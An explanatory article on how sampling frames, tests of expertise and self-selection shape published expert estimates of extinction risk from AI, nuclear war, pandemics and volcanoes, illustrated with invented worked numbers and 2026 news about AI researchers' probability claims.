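# Sampling frames for expert forecasts of catastrophic risk

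## What is a sampling frame, and why does it matter for forecasts of catastrophe?

A sampling frame is the list, or the rule that stands in for a list, from which researchers draw the people they survey. A pollster surveying voters can use the electoral register. Human extinction has never happened, so researchers cannot compute its probability from past cases. To estimate the chance of extinction, or of a disaster somewhat short of it, they survey specialists in AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics or climate. There is no register of these specialists, so the researchers must decide who counts as one, and the estimate they publish can depend a good deal on that decision.

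### Whom the figures of September 2026 speak for

In early September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic after three years of work on training models there and at OpenAI. He wrote on X that "the people building AI" earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. According to Hindustan Times' *How Would AI Actually Kill Us All?*, Evan Hubinger, who leads research at Anthropic on controlling future AI systems, agreed within minutes: "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" Hubinger put the chance above 10% within the next decade, but he introduced that estimate with "I personally think". Financial Express, in *'AI could kill all humans'*, cautioned readers against taking it for an official estimate by Anthropic.

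Geoffrey Hinton, the AI pioneer and Nobel laureate, told the BBC that 10% seemed to him "not an unreasonable estimate", and added at once that nobody really knows how to give a sensible one, as NDTV reported in *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?* Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, was blunter. Scribner (2026), in *Enough predictions*, reports his reply to a question about Hinton's estimates: the 10% is "not grounded on science", and coming from a scientist doesn't make it scientific. Huang has a figure of his own, a 0% chance of extinction by 2030. It has no better footing, since no scientific model can currently tell 0% from 5% or 10%, a point that Attack of the Fanboy makes in *What did Jensen Huang say about AI ending the world by 2030?*

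Huang's complaint is about evidence. Even if everybody in this exchange had reasoned impeccably, there would still be a separate question of whose views the figures represent. Readers easily mistake one person's estimate for a group's. The Los Angeles Times, in *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?*, correctly reported Hubinger's estimate as his own and as covering the next decade. But the summary at the top of the same article attributed it to "AI safety researchers at Anthropic" and changed the period to "this decade", which shortened it from about ten years to about four.

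Coxon made a claim about a group. So did Samuel Marks, another safety researcher at Anthropic, who said that people close to the technology tend to grow more concerned as they gain seniority, as Tom's Guide reported in *How AI 'Could kill us all'*. Both claims may well be true, but to support either, someone would have to question the staff, including those who have not posted anything. Tom's Guide found it interesting that Coxon's remaining colleagues didn't disagree with him. Some publicly agreed, but a colleague who thought the risk negligible may have stayed out of an argument that was drawing well over a hundred million views.

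Survey researchers call this self-selection, because people's own choices decide whether they end up in the data. It can start years before any survey. According to Hindustan Times, OpenAI and Anthropic were both founded to avoid catastrophe from AI and have attracted many employees who share that mission. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a cybersecurity researcher who considers the extinction arguments science fiction, says in CityNews' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026) that these arguments help the labs "recruit certain types of folks". If he is even partly right, a poll of every employee at both companies would still describe people who joined partly because of what they already believed. Marks's pattern might arise because experience makes people worry, or because worried people stay and win promotion. Coxon's case counts against the second explanation, since he left because he was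 worried.

### Why researchers ask experts at all

Expert elicitation is a set procedure for asking specialists to estimate a quantity that nobody can measure directly. *Use of expert knowledge to anticipate the future* (Bolger and Wright, 2016) describes it as a practical craft for getting the best possible estimates from people when hard evidence is lacking. Risk analysts have used it for earthquakes, volcanoes, climate change and threats to the food supply. They usually ask a group of experts for a probability distribution, which is a range of possible values with the chance of each.

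The procedure requires numbers because readers can interpret a verbal forecast very differently. In the same week that Coxon resigned, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had just joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, wrote of a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control over AI (quoted in Mint, *OpenAI's new safety hire Paul Christiano warns AI could 'kill' most people*), which one reader might take to mean 2% and another 40%.

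Bolger and Wright see little need for expert judgment in short-range forecasts with good historical data, beyond finding the data and choosing a method. The need grows as the horizon lengthens and data become scarcer, and extinction is an extreme case of both. But the same conditions make the experts harder to trust. Bolger and Wright argue that people judge uncertainty well only where they have been able to learn how, and where the task resembles their ordinary professional work. Weather forecasters find out the next day whether it rained, but nobody has ever had feedback on a forecast of human extinction, and building AI systems is not practice in making one. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) likewise gives slow feedback as a reason ordinary forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to the subject.

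Researchers can't score specialists on past extinction forecasts and pick the ten best. They tend instead to report what some group thinks, so the sampling frame matters because it determines who can be in that group.

### Five links from a population to a published figure

A survey starts with a target population, uses a sampling frame to choose a sample to invite, and publishes a figure based on the answers of those who respond. Errors in this process are easiest to see when everyone in the population can be listed. Suppose a country has 400 volcanologists (all numbers in this example are invented), and a researcher wants their average estimate of the chance that a certain volcano will erupt within fifty years.

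| Link | In the example | Error that can enter |
|---|---|---|
| Target population: the whole group whose views the researcher wants to describe | The 400 people who hold a research or monitoring post | A poor definition, for instance one that ignores relevant specialists in other fields |
| Sampling frame: the actual list or rule that supplies the names | The roll of the national volcanological society, with 340 names: 320 of the 400, plus 20 people who have retired | Coverage error: 80 working volcanologists are missing and 20 outsiders are present |
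| Invited sample: the people who receive the questionnaire | 200 names that the researcher draws by lot from the roll | Sampling error: the luck of the draw |
| Respondents: the people who answer | 80 of the 200 | Nonresponse bias, if the other 120 hold different views |
| Published figure: the number that readers see | The average of the 80 answers | Ambiguous questions, careless answers, an unsuitable kind of average |

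Coverage error arises when the frame leaves out members of the target population or includes outsiders. Nonresponse bias arises when the people who answer hold different views from those who were invited but did not answer. The two are easy to confuse because both involve missing people, but a researcher can do much more about nonresponse, since she has the names of the 120 people who did not answer. She can write to them again, or check whether they are older than the respondents or work in different places. The 80 volcanologists who never joined the society are not in her records, so even a response rate of 100% would leave them out.

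Now put some opinions into the example. Say the missing 80 work mostly at observatories, watch the volcano every day and would on average give it a 10% chance of erupting. The people on the roll would average 20%. The average for all 400 volcanologists is then 18%, so the frame has added two points before anybody has opened a questionnaire. Say also that people who expect an eruption are readier to spend half an hour on a survey about one, so that those who answer average 26% and those who don't average 16%. With 40% answering, the roll's average is still 20%, but the researcher sees only the 26%. She is six points above the people on her list and eight above the people she set out to describe. (How large the nonresponse part comes out depends on the share of people who stay silent and on how far their views differ.)

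Even the 18% would only tell us what volcanologists believe. Perfect sampling can't show whether they are right about the volcano.

On this scheme, Hubinger's 10% is a published figure with none of the earlier links behind it. He was the only respondent, and nobody selected him. This is no criticism of him, since he offered the figure as a personal view, but nobody can say how far it is from the average of any group.

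### Probability samples, convenience samples and the margin of error

The 200 volcanologists in the example form a probability sample, because everyone on the roll had a known chance of selection, 200 in 340. Statisticians can use these chances to calculate how much the result would vary from one draw to the next. The calculation covers only the people on the roll, because the 80 people missing from it had no chance of selection.

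A convenience sample consists of people who were easy to reach and willing to take part, and whose chances of selection are unknown. The researcher might question whoever attends a conference session on eruptions, or she might ask each volcanologist she knows to suggest others, which is called referral or snowball sampling. Referral could lead her to the observatory staff missing from the roll, and researchers often have few other options when no list exists. But people tend to suggest colleagues they know and get on with, so a chain of referrals can stay among people with similar views.

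Survey reports often give a margin of error for their averages. The usual 95% margin for a mean is 1.96 times the standard deviation of the answers (a measure of their spread), divided by the square root of the number of answers. If the 80 answers have a standard deviation of 18 percentage points, the margin is 1.96 × 18 / √80, or about 4 points. The researcher reports 26%, give or take 4 points. The average of all 400 volcanologists, 18%, is well outside that range, even though she calculated the margin correctly.

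The formula for the margin uses only the number of answers and their spread. It estimates how much the result would vary if a different 80 people had been picked at random from the same source, so it can't account for the observatory staff or the 120 people who didn't answer. A bigger survey doesn't help. If the researcher invites all 340 people on the roll and 40% answer as before, she gets 136 answers and around the same 26%, with a margin of about 3 points. Her result looks more precise, but the error is unchanged. Strictly speaking, the margin has also lost its original meaning, because she no longer selects anyone at random and is treating the people who chose to answer as a random sample.

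### Which experts, and which disaster

Studies of catastrophic risk mostly question two kinds of people, domain experts and superforecasters. Domain experts are chosen for their knowledge of a particular hazard, such as AI or nuclear weapons. Superforecasters are chosen for a top record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments, regardless of their subject knowledge. Superforecasters are much easier to list because tournament organisers keep the scores, although those scores come from questions that resolve quickly. Karger and colleagues treat the right mix of the two as an open problem because, they argue, no one knows in advance who will do this kind of forecasting best. The choice affects the resulting forecast. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, the domain experts gave higher probabilities of extinction than the superforecasters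 did.

Respondents also need to know which disaster they are forecasting. The XPT defined catastrophic risk as the chance that over 10% of humans die within five years, and extinction risk as the chance that humanity dies out or nearly so. Other studies use different thresholds. Even the XPT's lower threshold is very high. Karger and colleagues imagine a great-power war in the 2030s that kills at least 600 million people, roughly ten times the toll of the Second World War. But 600 million is about 7% of a world population of 8.3 billion, so a war with that death toll would not count as a catastrophe.

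Public estimates of AI risk mix these outcomes. Hubinger's 10% is for the death of every human within a decade. Hinton gave an estimate of 10% to 20% in August, which Scribner describes as the chance of "societal collapse". Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, said in 2025 that he saw a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", which could mean extinction, societal collapse or something else. Huang's 0% runs only to 2030, so he and Hubinger could both be right. In a later series of lectures, Christiano gave roughly even odds of an AI takeover if people build AI as fast and as easily as they can (Wiblin, 2026, *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*). A takeover need not kill everyone, and Christiano hopes people will do better than that condition assumes. These five numbers differ in the outcomes, periods and conditions they cover, so their average would not estimate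 the probability of any particular outcome.

Even when a survey asks everyone the same question, the researchers have to choose an average, and the choice matters more than usual for extreme risks because a few people give very high answers. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, regards extinction as the most likely outcome, according to Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*. If nine people answered 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 5, 5, 10 and 90%, the mean would be about 13%, higher than eight of the nine answers. The median, the middle answer, would be 3%, and would still be 3% if the last person had said 10% instead of 90%. The median can therefore conceal an alarmed minority, and a single very high answer can largely determine the mean. Neither average corrects for a bad sampling frame. If the researchers had recruited through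 the ninth person's friends and added three more answers of 90%, the mean would rise to about 32% and the median to 5%.

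## Who counts as an expert on an event that has never happened, and why is there no list?

The invented volcanologists had a professional society with a membership roll. No society or university certifies anyone as qualified to judge whether humanity will die out. Estimates of the risk still rely heavily on opinion. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, reviewed 66 sources that put a probability on some threat to humanity or civilisation. They found that 45% of these, including every source on AI, relied at least partly on subjective opinion, the author's or someone else's, without direct reference to a model, data or analytical argument. Anyone collecting such opinions needs a test of expertise.

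### Five tests and four people

Researchers use five main tests of expertise, alone or in combination: publications and citations, jobs and credentials (such as a doctorate or a post at a relevant institute), a minimum number of hours spent on the risk itself, nomination by accepted experts, and records in forecasting tournaments. The organisers of the XPT used more than one test because they wanted both domain experts and superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes these as groups with "distinctive claims to knowledge about humanity's future".

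In *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) used a different mix of tests to choose people to ask about what AI companies should do to reduce risk. They chose relevant sectors, then organisations within each sector, then people within each organisation, and finally added some individuals from elsewhere. They judged people by their role and by the number, quality and relevance of their publications, and also considered who was available and willing. They call the resulting list of 92 names a purposive sample, meaning that researchers pick the members by judgment to suit the study, so another team following the same four steps could easily have picked a different 92.

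Some of these tests are probably better than others. Bolger and Wright report a ranking that puts a CV first, then the opinion of peers, then a person's opinion of himself, and status (titles, a high media profile) last. But they also report that nobody has shown citations to be a sound basis for giving one expert's answer more weight than another's. Both claims can be true if a CV helps to keep non-experts off a panel but is little help in deciding which experts to trust most.

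Four hypothetical people estimate the chance that humanity will be extinct by 2100. A computer-vision researcher, who has 40,000 citations for work on recognising objects in photographs and has never studied risk, says 1%. A think-tank researcher, who has written reports and essays about human extinction for eight years but no technical paper in any science, says 15%. A virologist at a government laboratory, who works on defences against engineered pathogens and has published very little because most of this work is secret, says 4%. An accountant, who is also a superforecaster and spent a few weekends on a tournament about global catastrophes, says 0.5%.

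| Test, written as a rule | Who passes | Average of their answers |
|---|---|---|
| Publications: at least 1,000 citations in a relevant science | Vision researcher | 1% |
| Job: a research post concerned with AI, pathogens or global risks | Vision researcher, think-tank researcher, virologist | 6.7% |
| Hours: at least 1,000 spent on disasters that could kill much of humanity | Think-tank researcher, virologist | 9.5% |
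| Nomination: two extinction researchers suggest the name | Think-tank researcher, superforecaster | 7.8% |
| Forecasting record: top 2% in a scored tournament | Superforecaster | 0.5% |

No two tests let in the same people, and the average runs from 0.5% to 9.5% although nobody has changed their mind.

The details of each rule also affect who qualifies. The accountant gets nominated because extinction researchers met him at the tournament. Nobody nominates the virologist, because the colleagues who could vouch for her also do classified work. If nominations had started in a computer science department, the list would probably include the vision researcher instead of the think-tank researcher. If the citation threshold were raised to 50,000, none of these people would pass.

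The tests also conflate two kinds of ability that Bolger and Wright distinguish. Substantive expertise is knowledge of the subject, and normative expertise is command of the agreed methods for stating that knowledge, including how to express uncertainty as a probability. The virologist may have substantive expertise but lack the accountant's practice with probabilities, and the accountant knows little virology. Respondents to a survey on the probability of extinction need both kinds of expertise.

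It isn't settled whether training can supply what is missing. Beard and colleagues, citing a 2014 business handbook by Douglas Hubbard, say that a few hours' practice teaches most people to judge reliably how uncertain they are. In 2016, Bolger and Wright considered the benefit of training still unproven and added that experts are often unwilling to spend time on it.

### Expertise needs feedback

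All five tests are substitutes for watching someone do the job well. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Kahneman and Klein set out when a person can become good at making judgments. The two psychologists had expected to disagree. Gary Klein had studied fire company commanders, who usually thought of only one course of action in a fire and needed no other. Daniel Kahneman had assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army. He felt certain that he could tell who would do well, and he still felt certain after the training school's statistics showed that his assessments were nearly worthless.

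They eventually agreed, much as Bolger and Wright do, that skill needs a predictable environment and a chance to learn its regularities. They also agreed that a person's confidence does not reliably indicate accuracy.

Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, tried to explain why researchers on decision-making tended to find experts disappointing while researchers on cognition tended to find them impressive. He noticed that the two groups had studied different kinds of experts. The decision researchers had looked mainly at people who judge human behaviour, such as clinical psychologists, and the cognition researchers at experts in stable subjects, such as physics. He argued that experts do well when the task repeats, when they get feedback and when they can break the problem into parts, but badly when the task is unique and depends on what people will do.

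Forecasting extinction does about as badly on these criteria as any task could. Extinction depends on human behaviour and on technologies that keep changing, and it can happen only once. But a specialist can break the problem into parts, and some of those parts provide feedback, as when virologists find out whether an experiment worked.

Nomination by peers suffers most from the lack of feedback. Shanteau defined experts, for practical purposes, as people recognised by their profession as able to perform at the highest level. Kahneman and Klein accept this definition only if there is evidence that the profession's consensus reflects real success. Firefighters can meet this condition because they have seen enough fires to judge when one would have spread less under a different captain. Extinction researchers can tell a careful paper from a sloppy one, but they have never seen a colleague's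 estimate proved right or wrong. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, include superior, reproducible performance in their definition of expertise, and warn against relying on nominations and then treating a style of reasoning as the standard. By their definition, there are no experts on extinction, though there are experts on many subjects relevant to it.

Researchers have tried to find replacements for feedback. The mathematician Roger Cooke devised a method in which experts first answer questions whose answers the researcher knows or can easily find out, and those who do well get more weight on the question that matters. Beard and colleagues consider this method ill suited to extinction. A researcher could test experts on near-term milestones in AI, but Beard's team sees no obvious way to work out how success over a year or two relates to success over a century. Weighting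 experts by their peers' ratings avoids the need for test questions, but the team thinks such weights often mean little or nothing.

Jonathan Bamber and Willy Aspinall tested experts for consistency instead. They asked specialists twice, two years apart, how much sea-level rise to expect from melting ice sheets, and did not let them look up their first answers. But an answer may change because the expert was guessing or because she has learnt something since, and the researcher can't easily tell which.

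M. Granger Morgan, who has written on the use and abuse of expert elicitation, warns against relying on opinion about highly ambiguous phenomena, where there may be no reliable expertise. Beard and colleagues cite this warning but still want more expert elicitation in this field, provided it is structured. They favour the Delphi technique, in which panel members answer in several rounds and see an anonymous summary of everyone's answers and reasons before each new round. They argue that it combines knowledge from several disciplines and makes people justify their answers. This argument holds even if no panel member is a proven forecaster, but the choice of members then matters more, and Beard and colleagues note that a biased choice can turn a Delphi study into a self-fulfilling prophecy.

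### How an outsider can choose

Whoever draws up a sampling frame is a layperson in most of the subjects it must cover. The philosopher Alvin Goldman argued in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001) that a layperson has five kinds of evidence when supposed experts disagree: the arguments they give, the number of other experts who agree with each of them, assessments by people able to judge experts (including credentials), the experts' interests and biases, and their track records.

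Goldman thought track records were especially useful for judging who is an expert. A layperson who can't predict an eclipse can still check whether an astronomer's prediction was right. Forecasts of extinction leave no such record, and credentials don't help much either, because the existing ones are in related subjects.

The number of experts who hold a view is also a weak guide, because ten people from one institute who read the same books and eat lunch together may provide little more evidence than one of them. Goldman pointed out that extra believers add little if they follow a leader. Beard and colleagues have the same worry about surveys in this field. Participants often fill them in at conferences, and many of the communities are so close-knit that even anonymous answers from home may not be independent.

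That leaves arguments and interests as evidence for judging an expert. A layperson can follow at least part of an argument, such as whether someone can answer the obvious objection, although a practised debater will look better than he should. She can also check for financial interests. An engineer at an AI company may own shares in it, and a think-tank researcher's salary may come from donors who take the risk seriously. But a questionnaire that collects only probabilities misses this evidence.

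The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans, in *Rethinking Expertise* (2007), sort experts by what they can do. People with contributory expertise can do the work of a field. People with interactional expertise can discuss that work fluently because they have spent a long time among those who do it, even though they can't do it themselves. Collins spent years with physicists who search for gravitational waves, and when a panel of them compared his written answers to technical questions with a colleague's, they could not tell which were his. Referred expertise is skill from one field used in another, as when a physicist goes on to manage a project in a different science.

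On this scheme, the vision researcher has contributory expertise in computer vision, which is only loosely related to extinction. Nobody has contributory expertise in extinction. The think-tank researcher may have interactional expertise in several relevant sciences, if she has spent time with the scientists and not just read about them, and the superforecaster offers something close to referred expertise. Collins and Evans give a reason to include people like the think-tank researcher on a panel, which is that somebody has to connect the sciences. They also show why selecting by citation count will miss her. But fluency is hard to check, since a person who picked up the vocabulary from blog posts may sound much the same to the researcher compiling the list.

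### Dividing one scenario among the disciplines

Extinction through AI can serve as an example. In one common version of the scenario, AI systems become very capable, people lose control of them, the systems obtain some means of killing everyone, and human efforts to stop them fail.

| Step | What a forecaster would have to know | Who knows most about it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Whether AI systems will plan and act well enough to overcome human opposition | Machine-learning researchers, engineers who train the largest models |
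| Loss of control | Whether such systems would pursue aims that their owners can't correct | AI safety researchers, computer-security specialists, people who study how firms and states supervise technology |
| Means of harm | What could kill everyone, and how hard it is to obtain | Virologists, nuclear-weapons specialists, engineers who know food and power supplies |
| Failure of response | Why governments, doctors and survivors would not stop it in time | Public-health and emergency planners, military officers, political scientists |

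Nobody has worked in all four rows. A machine-learning researcher who gives a probability of extinction is a specialist in the first row, and perhaps the second, but knows the others only as an interested reader.

Beard and colleagues explain that the probability of an unprecedented event at the end of a chain is the product of the probabilities of the steps, each conditional on the steps before it. Suppose specialists in each step would put the four probabilities at 60%, 20%, 25% and 20% (invented numbers again), which gives a product of 0.6%. A machine-learning researcher who gets capability right but guesses double the specialists' figures for the other three steps arrives at 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.4, or 4.8%. An emergency planner who gets the response right but guesses half the specialists' figures for the other three arrives at 0.3 × 0.1 × 0.125 × 0.2, or 0.075%. Neither is off by more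 than a factor of two at any step, but their answers differ by a factor of 64.

A researcher could instead ask each group only about its own step and multiply the results. Risk analysts do something similar with fault trees, diagrams that trace a failure back to the events that could combine to cause it, and Beard and colleagues list one for AI. This approach requires four sampling frames instead of one, and specialists who will reason about odd hypotheticals. The virologist, for example, has to estimate what an AI system could do with a pathogen, assuming people have already lost control of the system. The chain also covers only one route to extinction, since a person could cause extinction by misusing an obedient AI system, without the second step ever happening.

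Beard and colleagues note that averaging also causes problems. Suppose three people put the chance of superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) at 10%, 50% and 90%, and the chance that it would then cause extinction at 60%, 40% and 2%. The medians are 50% and 40%, which multiply to 20%. But multiplying each person's two answers first gives 6%, 20% and 1.8%, with a median of 6%, so a researcher could publish either 20% or 6% from the same answers.

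### Whose names are public

Climate change comes closest to having a register of experts. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science, publishes the names of the several hundred authors of each main assessment. Governments and observer organisations nominate them and the panel's officers choose among the nominees, so the list reflects two rounds of selection. The authors also have practice with uncertainty, because the panel prescribes separate terms for how probable a finding is and how much confidence it deserves. But the list doesn't identify who knows about catastrophe, since an author can know how far the planet may warm without knowing whether a society could survive it. According to Beard and colleagues, most climate models, including the IPCC's, were not made to assess catastrophic risks, so catastrophic outcomes appear in them as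 outliers, and scientists disagree over whether to worry about these or dismiss them as failures of the model.

AI also has public lists, since the large research conferences print the authors' names on every paper. The lists are long and easy to use, but they cover only people who publish at these conferences. Jacob Coxon, who trained models at two companies, would be listed only if he had been named as an author on a conference paper. AI policy specialists who write reports are often missing, as is nearly everyone in the last two rows of the scenario table.

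Schuett and colleagues reached company staff because they selected people by role as well as by publications. Their results suggest that a frame of academics alone would have made the proposed safety practices look less popular. On a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), agreement averaged 1.54 among respondents from AI companies and 1.16 among academics, although the groups did not differ significantly on any single practice. Those questions were about policy, and the gap may be larger, smaller or reversed for estimates of the probability of extinction.

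There is no obvious place to start a list of experts on nuclear war. Political scientists study deterrence, engineers study warning systems, and climate modellers and crop scientists study what the smoke from burning cities would do to harvests. They attend different conferences and publish in different journals. Many of those who know most about how a launch order would travel hold security clearances and can't discuss it. Rowe and Beard (2018), in *Probabilities, methodologies and the evidence base in existential risk assessments*, quote one analysis that put the annual probability of accidental nuclear war between the United States and Russia between 0.001% and 7%, with 90% confidence. The upper end is 7,000 times the lower, even though the estimate covers only one route to war between two countries.

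Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI) argues that a researcher has to ask both how likely an event is and how likely it is to be severe enough to pass the threshold, whether that is the collapse of civilisation or extinction. He makes this point in his reply to Beard, Rowe and Fox, which he summarises in GCRI's *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe*. For nuclear war, a specialist in deterrence can help with the first question. The second calls for a different list of people because it depends on food, disease and government after the war.

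Secrecy keeps some experts on engineered pandemics from speaking, and those who can speak disagree sharply. Beard and colleagues describe a dispute over experiments that make influenza viruses more dangerous in order to study them. Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby, who wrote in favour of a moratorium, estimated the risk that this work would cause a global pandemic, and so did Ron Fouchier, a virologist who did such experiments. They used the same simple model, multiplying the chance that a laboratory worker catches the virus by the chance that it then escapes into the population, but the two estimates differed by a factor of more than ten million. All three people would count as experts under any test based on publications. With a gap that wide, the average in a survey would depend mostly on which of them responded.

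Some specialists also don't want to be on a list. In an unpublished study that Beard and colleagues describe, David Manheim interviewed experts in infectious disease about a natural outbreak that kills a billion people. The experts had little grounding in probability, and at first they disputed that such an outbreak was possible. Manheim pointed to other natural events with catastrophic effects and asked for a fundamental reason why disease should be different. He then had them work out what properties the pathogen would need. All but one eventually accepted that it was possible, and the one who didn't could now give a reason, which was that public-health measures would always be enough. Even so, they refused to let him quote them, because they thought that merely discussing such extreme events could harm their reputations. If he had sent them a questionnaire instead, they would probably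 have put the probability at zero or not replied.

The field that studies extinction in general is the easiest to list because it is small. Beard and colleagues describe it as the staff of a few institutes, such as the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge and the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford (which closed in 2024), and others who deliberately direct their research towards such risks. Staff pages and bibliographies would supply most of the names. But many of the sources in their review came from people in neither group, so even a complete list of the field would leave out much of the relevant knowledge. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp want the field to become more diverse.

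R. W. Decker's 1990 estimate of how often supervolcanoes erupt is higher than most others, and volcanologists often regard it as pessimistic. Beard and colleagues found that extinction researchers nevertheless cite it widely. A survey of those researchers would collect Decker's figure many times from people who had all read it in the same place.

Asking the volcanologists as well takes time and money. Baum observed that, of the ten methods Beard and colleagues rated, those that scored well for quality of results scored badly for ease of use. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020) agreed in *Existential Risk Assessment* that this trade-off exists, but replied that researchers in the field could easily improve on both counts.

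## How does self-selection change the result?

A list of experts determines only who can be invited. Whether an expert's estimate reaches the published figure also depends on whether she chooses to enter the field, accept the invitation, answer the question about extinction, and finish the survey. If people with one opinion are more likely to make any of these choices than people with another, the average shifts, even if nobody lies or changes their mind.

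### Choosing the field

People who think a risk is negligible seldom make a career of studying it, so a survey of extinction-risk specialists leaves out many sceptics.

Suppose that of 10,000 computer science graduates (the numerical examples here are invented), 1,000 put the chance of extinction through AI at 20% and 9,000 put it at 1%. Their average is 2.9%. If 50 of the first group and 9 of the second become risk researchers, the average in their new field is 17.1%. Suppose instead that all 59 started out at about 3%, and that years of reading and argument moved them to 17%. A survey of the field would give the same result, so it can't show whether the figure reflects what the researchers believed before they knew much about the subject or what they learnt. Both can also contribute, since worry may draw people into the field and study may then raise or lower their estimates.

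Specialists may be more concerned about extinction because they know more about it. Nearly all oncologists believe that smoking causes cancer, and nobody dismisses their view because they chose to go into oncology. But nearly all homeopaths believe in homeopathy, so agreement within a profession isn't enough to show that a belief is justified. Outsiders can distinguish these two cases only because they have clinical trials and patient records. No comparable evidence exists for extinction, so outsiders have to judge the specialists' concern by their arguments.

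The circularity is also limited because people who give low estimates may still care about the risk. A 1% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 80 million expected deaths, so someone who believes that estimate could reasonably spend a career working on the problem. People have a clear reason to stay out of the field only if their estimate is close to zero or they think nothing can be done.

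Selection also affects the supposedly neutral groups. A student who thinks AI will probably kill everyone is less likely to take a job building it, and an engineer who comes to think so later may resign, as Jacob Coxon did. If machine-learning engineers give modest estimates, the reason may be their knowledge of the technology or that more worried people avoided or left the field. Researchers can't settle this by surveying experts who had no prior opinion, because people rarely get to know a subject well without being interested in it.

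Self-selection also affects who leaves risk research. A researcher who studies extinction for three years and concludes that the chance is tiny will probably leave the field, and a survey of the field will then miss someone who changed her mind through study. To separate the effect of learning from that of prior belief, researchers would have to survey students before they choose a career and again years later, including those who went into other fields.

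### Accepting the invitation

Survey statisticians have an exact expression for what can go wrong after the invitations go out. Give each person on the list a probability of responding, p, and an opinion, y. Someone who is twice as likely to answer counts, on average, for twice as much in the result, so the respondents' mean will be close to the sum of p × y over the whole list, divided by the sum of p. Subtracting the true mean leaves the bias:

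bias of the respondents' mean = covariance of p and y ÷ average of p

Covariance measures whether two quantities rise and fall together. It is the average, over everyone on the list, of (p minus the average p) times (y minus the average y). If worried people are more likely to answer, the covariance is positive and the published mean is too high. The covariance and the bias are both zero when the likelihood of answering is unrelated to opinion, even if hardly anyone responds.

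Suppose a list has 1,000 researchers, of whom 200 would forecast 20% and 800 would forecast 1%, so the true mean is 4.8%. If 30% of the first group and 10% of the second respond, there are 60 answers of 20% and 80 answers of 1%, and the average response probability is 14%. To calculate the bias, each researcher's response probability minus the average is multiplied by their forecast minus the true mean. The product is 0.16 × 15.2, or about 2.43, for each researcher in the first group, and −0.04 × −3.8, or about 0.15, for each in the second. The average product over all 1,000 is 0.608, and dividing it by 0.14 gives a bias of 4.3 percentage points. The respondents' mean is therefore 9.1%, nearly double the true mean. The median is still 1%, because more than half of the respondents gave that answer.

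Now suppose that 45% of the worried researchers respond, while the response rate among the others stays at 10%. The survey then receives 90 answers of 20% and 80 answers of 1%. The median jumps to 20%, but the mean rises only to 11.1%.

| Response rate of the 200 who say 20% | Response rate of the 800 who say 1% | Overall response rate | Mean of the answers | Median of the answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
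| 100% | 100% | 100% | 4.8% | 1% |
| 30% | 10% | 14% | 9.1% | 1% |
| 15% | 5% | 7% | 9.1% | 1% |
| 45% | 10% | 17% | 11.1% | 20% |
| 60% | 40% | 44% | 6.2% | 1% |
| 5% | 10% | 9% | 3.1% | 1% |

In this example, self-selection has little effect on the median until the worried researchers become a majority of those who answer, at which point the median shifts abruptly. With 200 worried researchers and 800 others, that happens once the worried are more than four times as likely to respond as the others. If the split were 400 to 600, it would happen once they were more than one and a half times as likely. The median is therefore much safer from self-selection on questions where most of a profession agrees than on those where opinion is evenly divided.

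Real answers spread over many values, so the median usually moves in smaller steps, but it can still move further than the mean. Suppose five groups of 200 researchers would answer 0.5, 2, 5, 10 and 20% respectively, giving a median of 5% and a mean of 7.5%. If 10% of each of the first three groups respond, 20% of the fourth and 30% of the fifth, the median doubles to 10%, while the mean rises by less than half, to 10.9%. Publishing only the median therefore doesn't protect against self-selection. Publishing only the mean doesn't either, because any link between opinion and response shifts it at least a little.

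### Interest in the topic

The example assumes that worried people are more willing to answer. Survey researchers have tested the more general idea that people prefer to answer surveys on subjects that interest them.

Groves, Presser and Dipko (2004), in *The Role of Topic Interest in Survey Participation Decisions*, offered surveys on five topics to samples from five populations whose members had known connections with those topics, under two incentive conditions. They expected that people interested in a topic would cooperate more than others, that money would narrow this difference, and that the difference would affect important survey results. Gummer, Bartholomäus and Weiß (2026), in *Respondents' Preferred Survey Topics*, report that the 2004 study did find that people were more likely to take part if the topic interested them.

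A 2006 experiment by Robert Groves and colleagues shows how self-selection can change a survey's result. They posted questionnaires to members of the American Birding Association, contributors to the World Wildlife Fund and members of the general public. The birders responded at much higher rates than the other two groups when the stated topic was birds. Among the World Wildlife Fund contributors who replied, many more reported having watched birds in the past year when the stated topic was birds than when it was the design of indoor shopping malls. A $2 payment with the letter weakened the effect, presumably because it gave people with no interest in birds a reason to reply.

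Tourangeau, Groves and colleagues describe this experiment in *The Presentation of a Web Survey, Nonresponse and Measurement Error* (2009) and add two cautions. First, Groves's team had run several experiments that varied the apparent topic, and the topic had a significant effect only in this one. Second, the bird questionnaire had a large picture of a bird on its cover, which may have reminded people of bird-watching they would otherwise have forgotten. Some of the difference could therefore come from how people answered rather than from who answered.

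In an experiment, Tourangeau's team invited 3,000 members of two commercial web panels to a second survey, a few weeks after they had completed a first one. The invitation named one of three invented sponsors: a gun owners' coalition, a campaign group for people harmed by guns, or a neutral-sounding crime research centre. The stated topic was either crime prevention or gun control. Neither the sponsor nor the topic made much difference to who took part. But people who thought they were answering for the gun owners supported gun control less than they had in the first survey.

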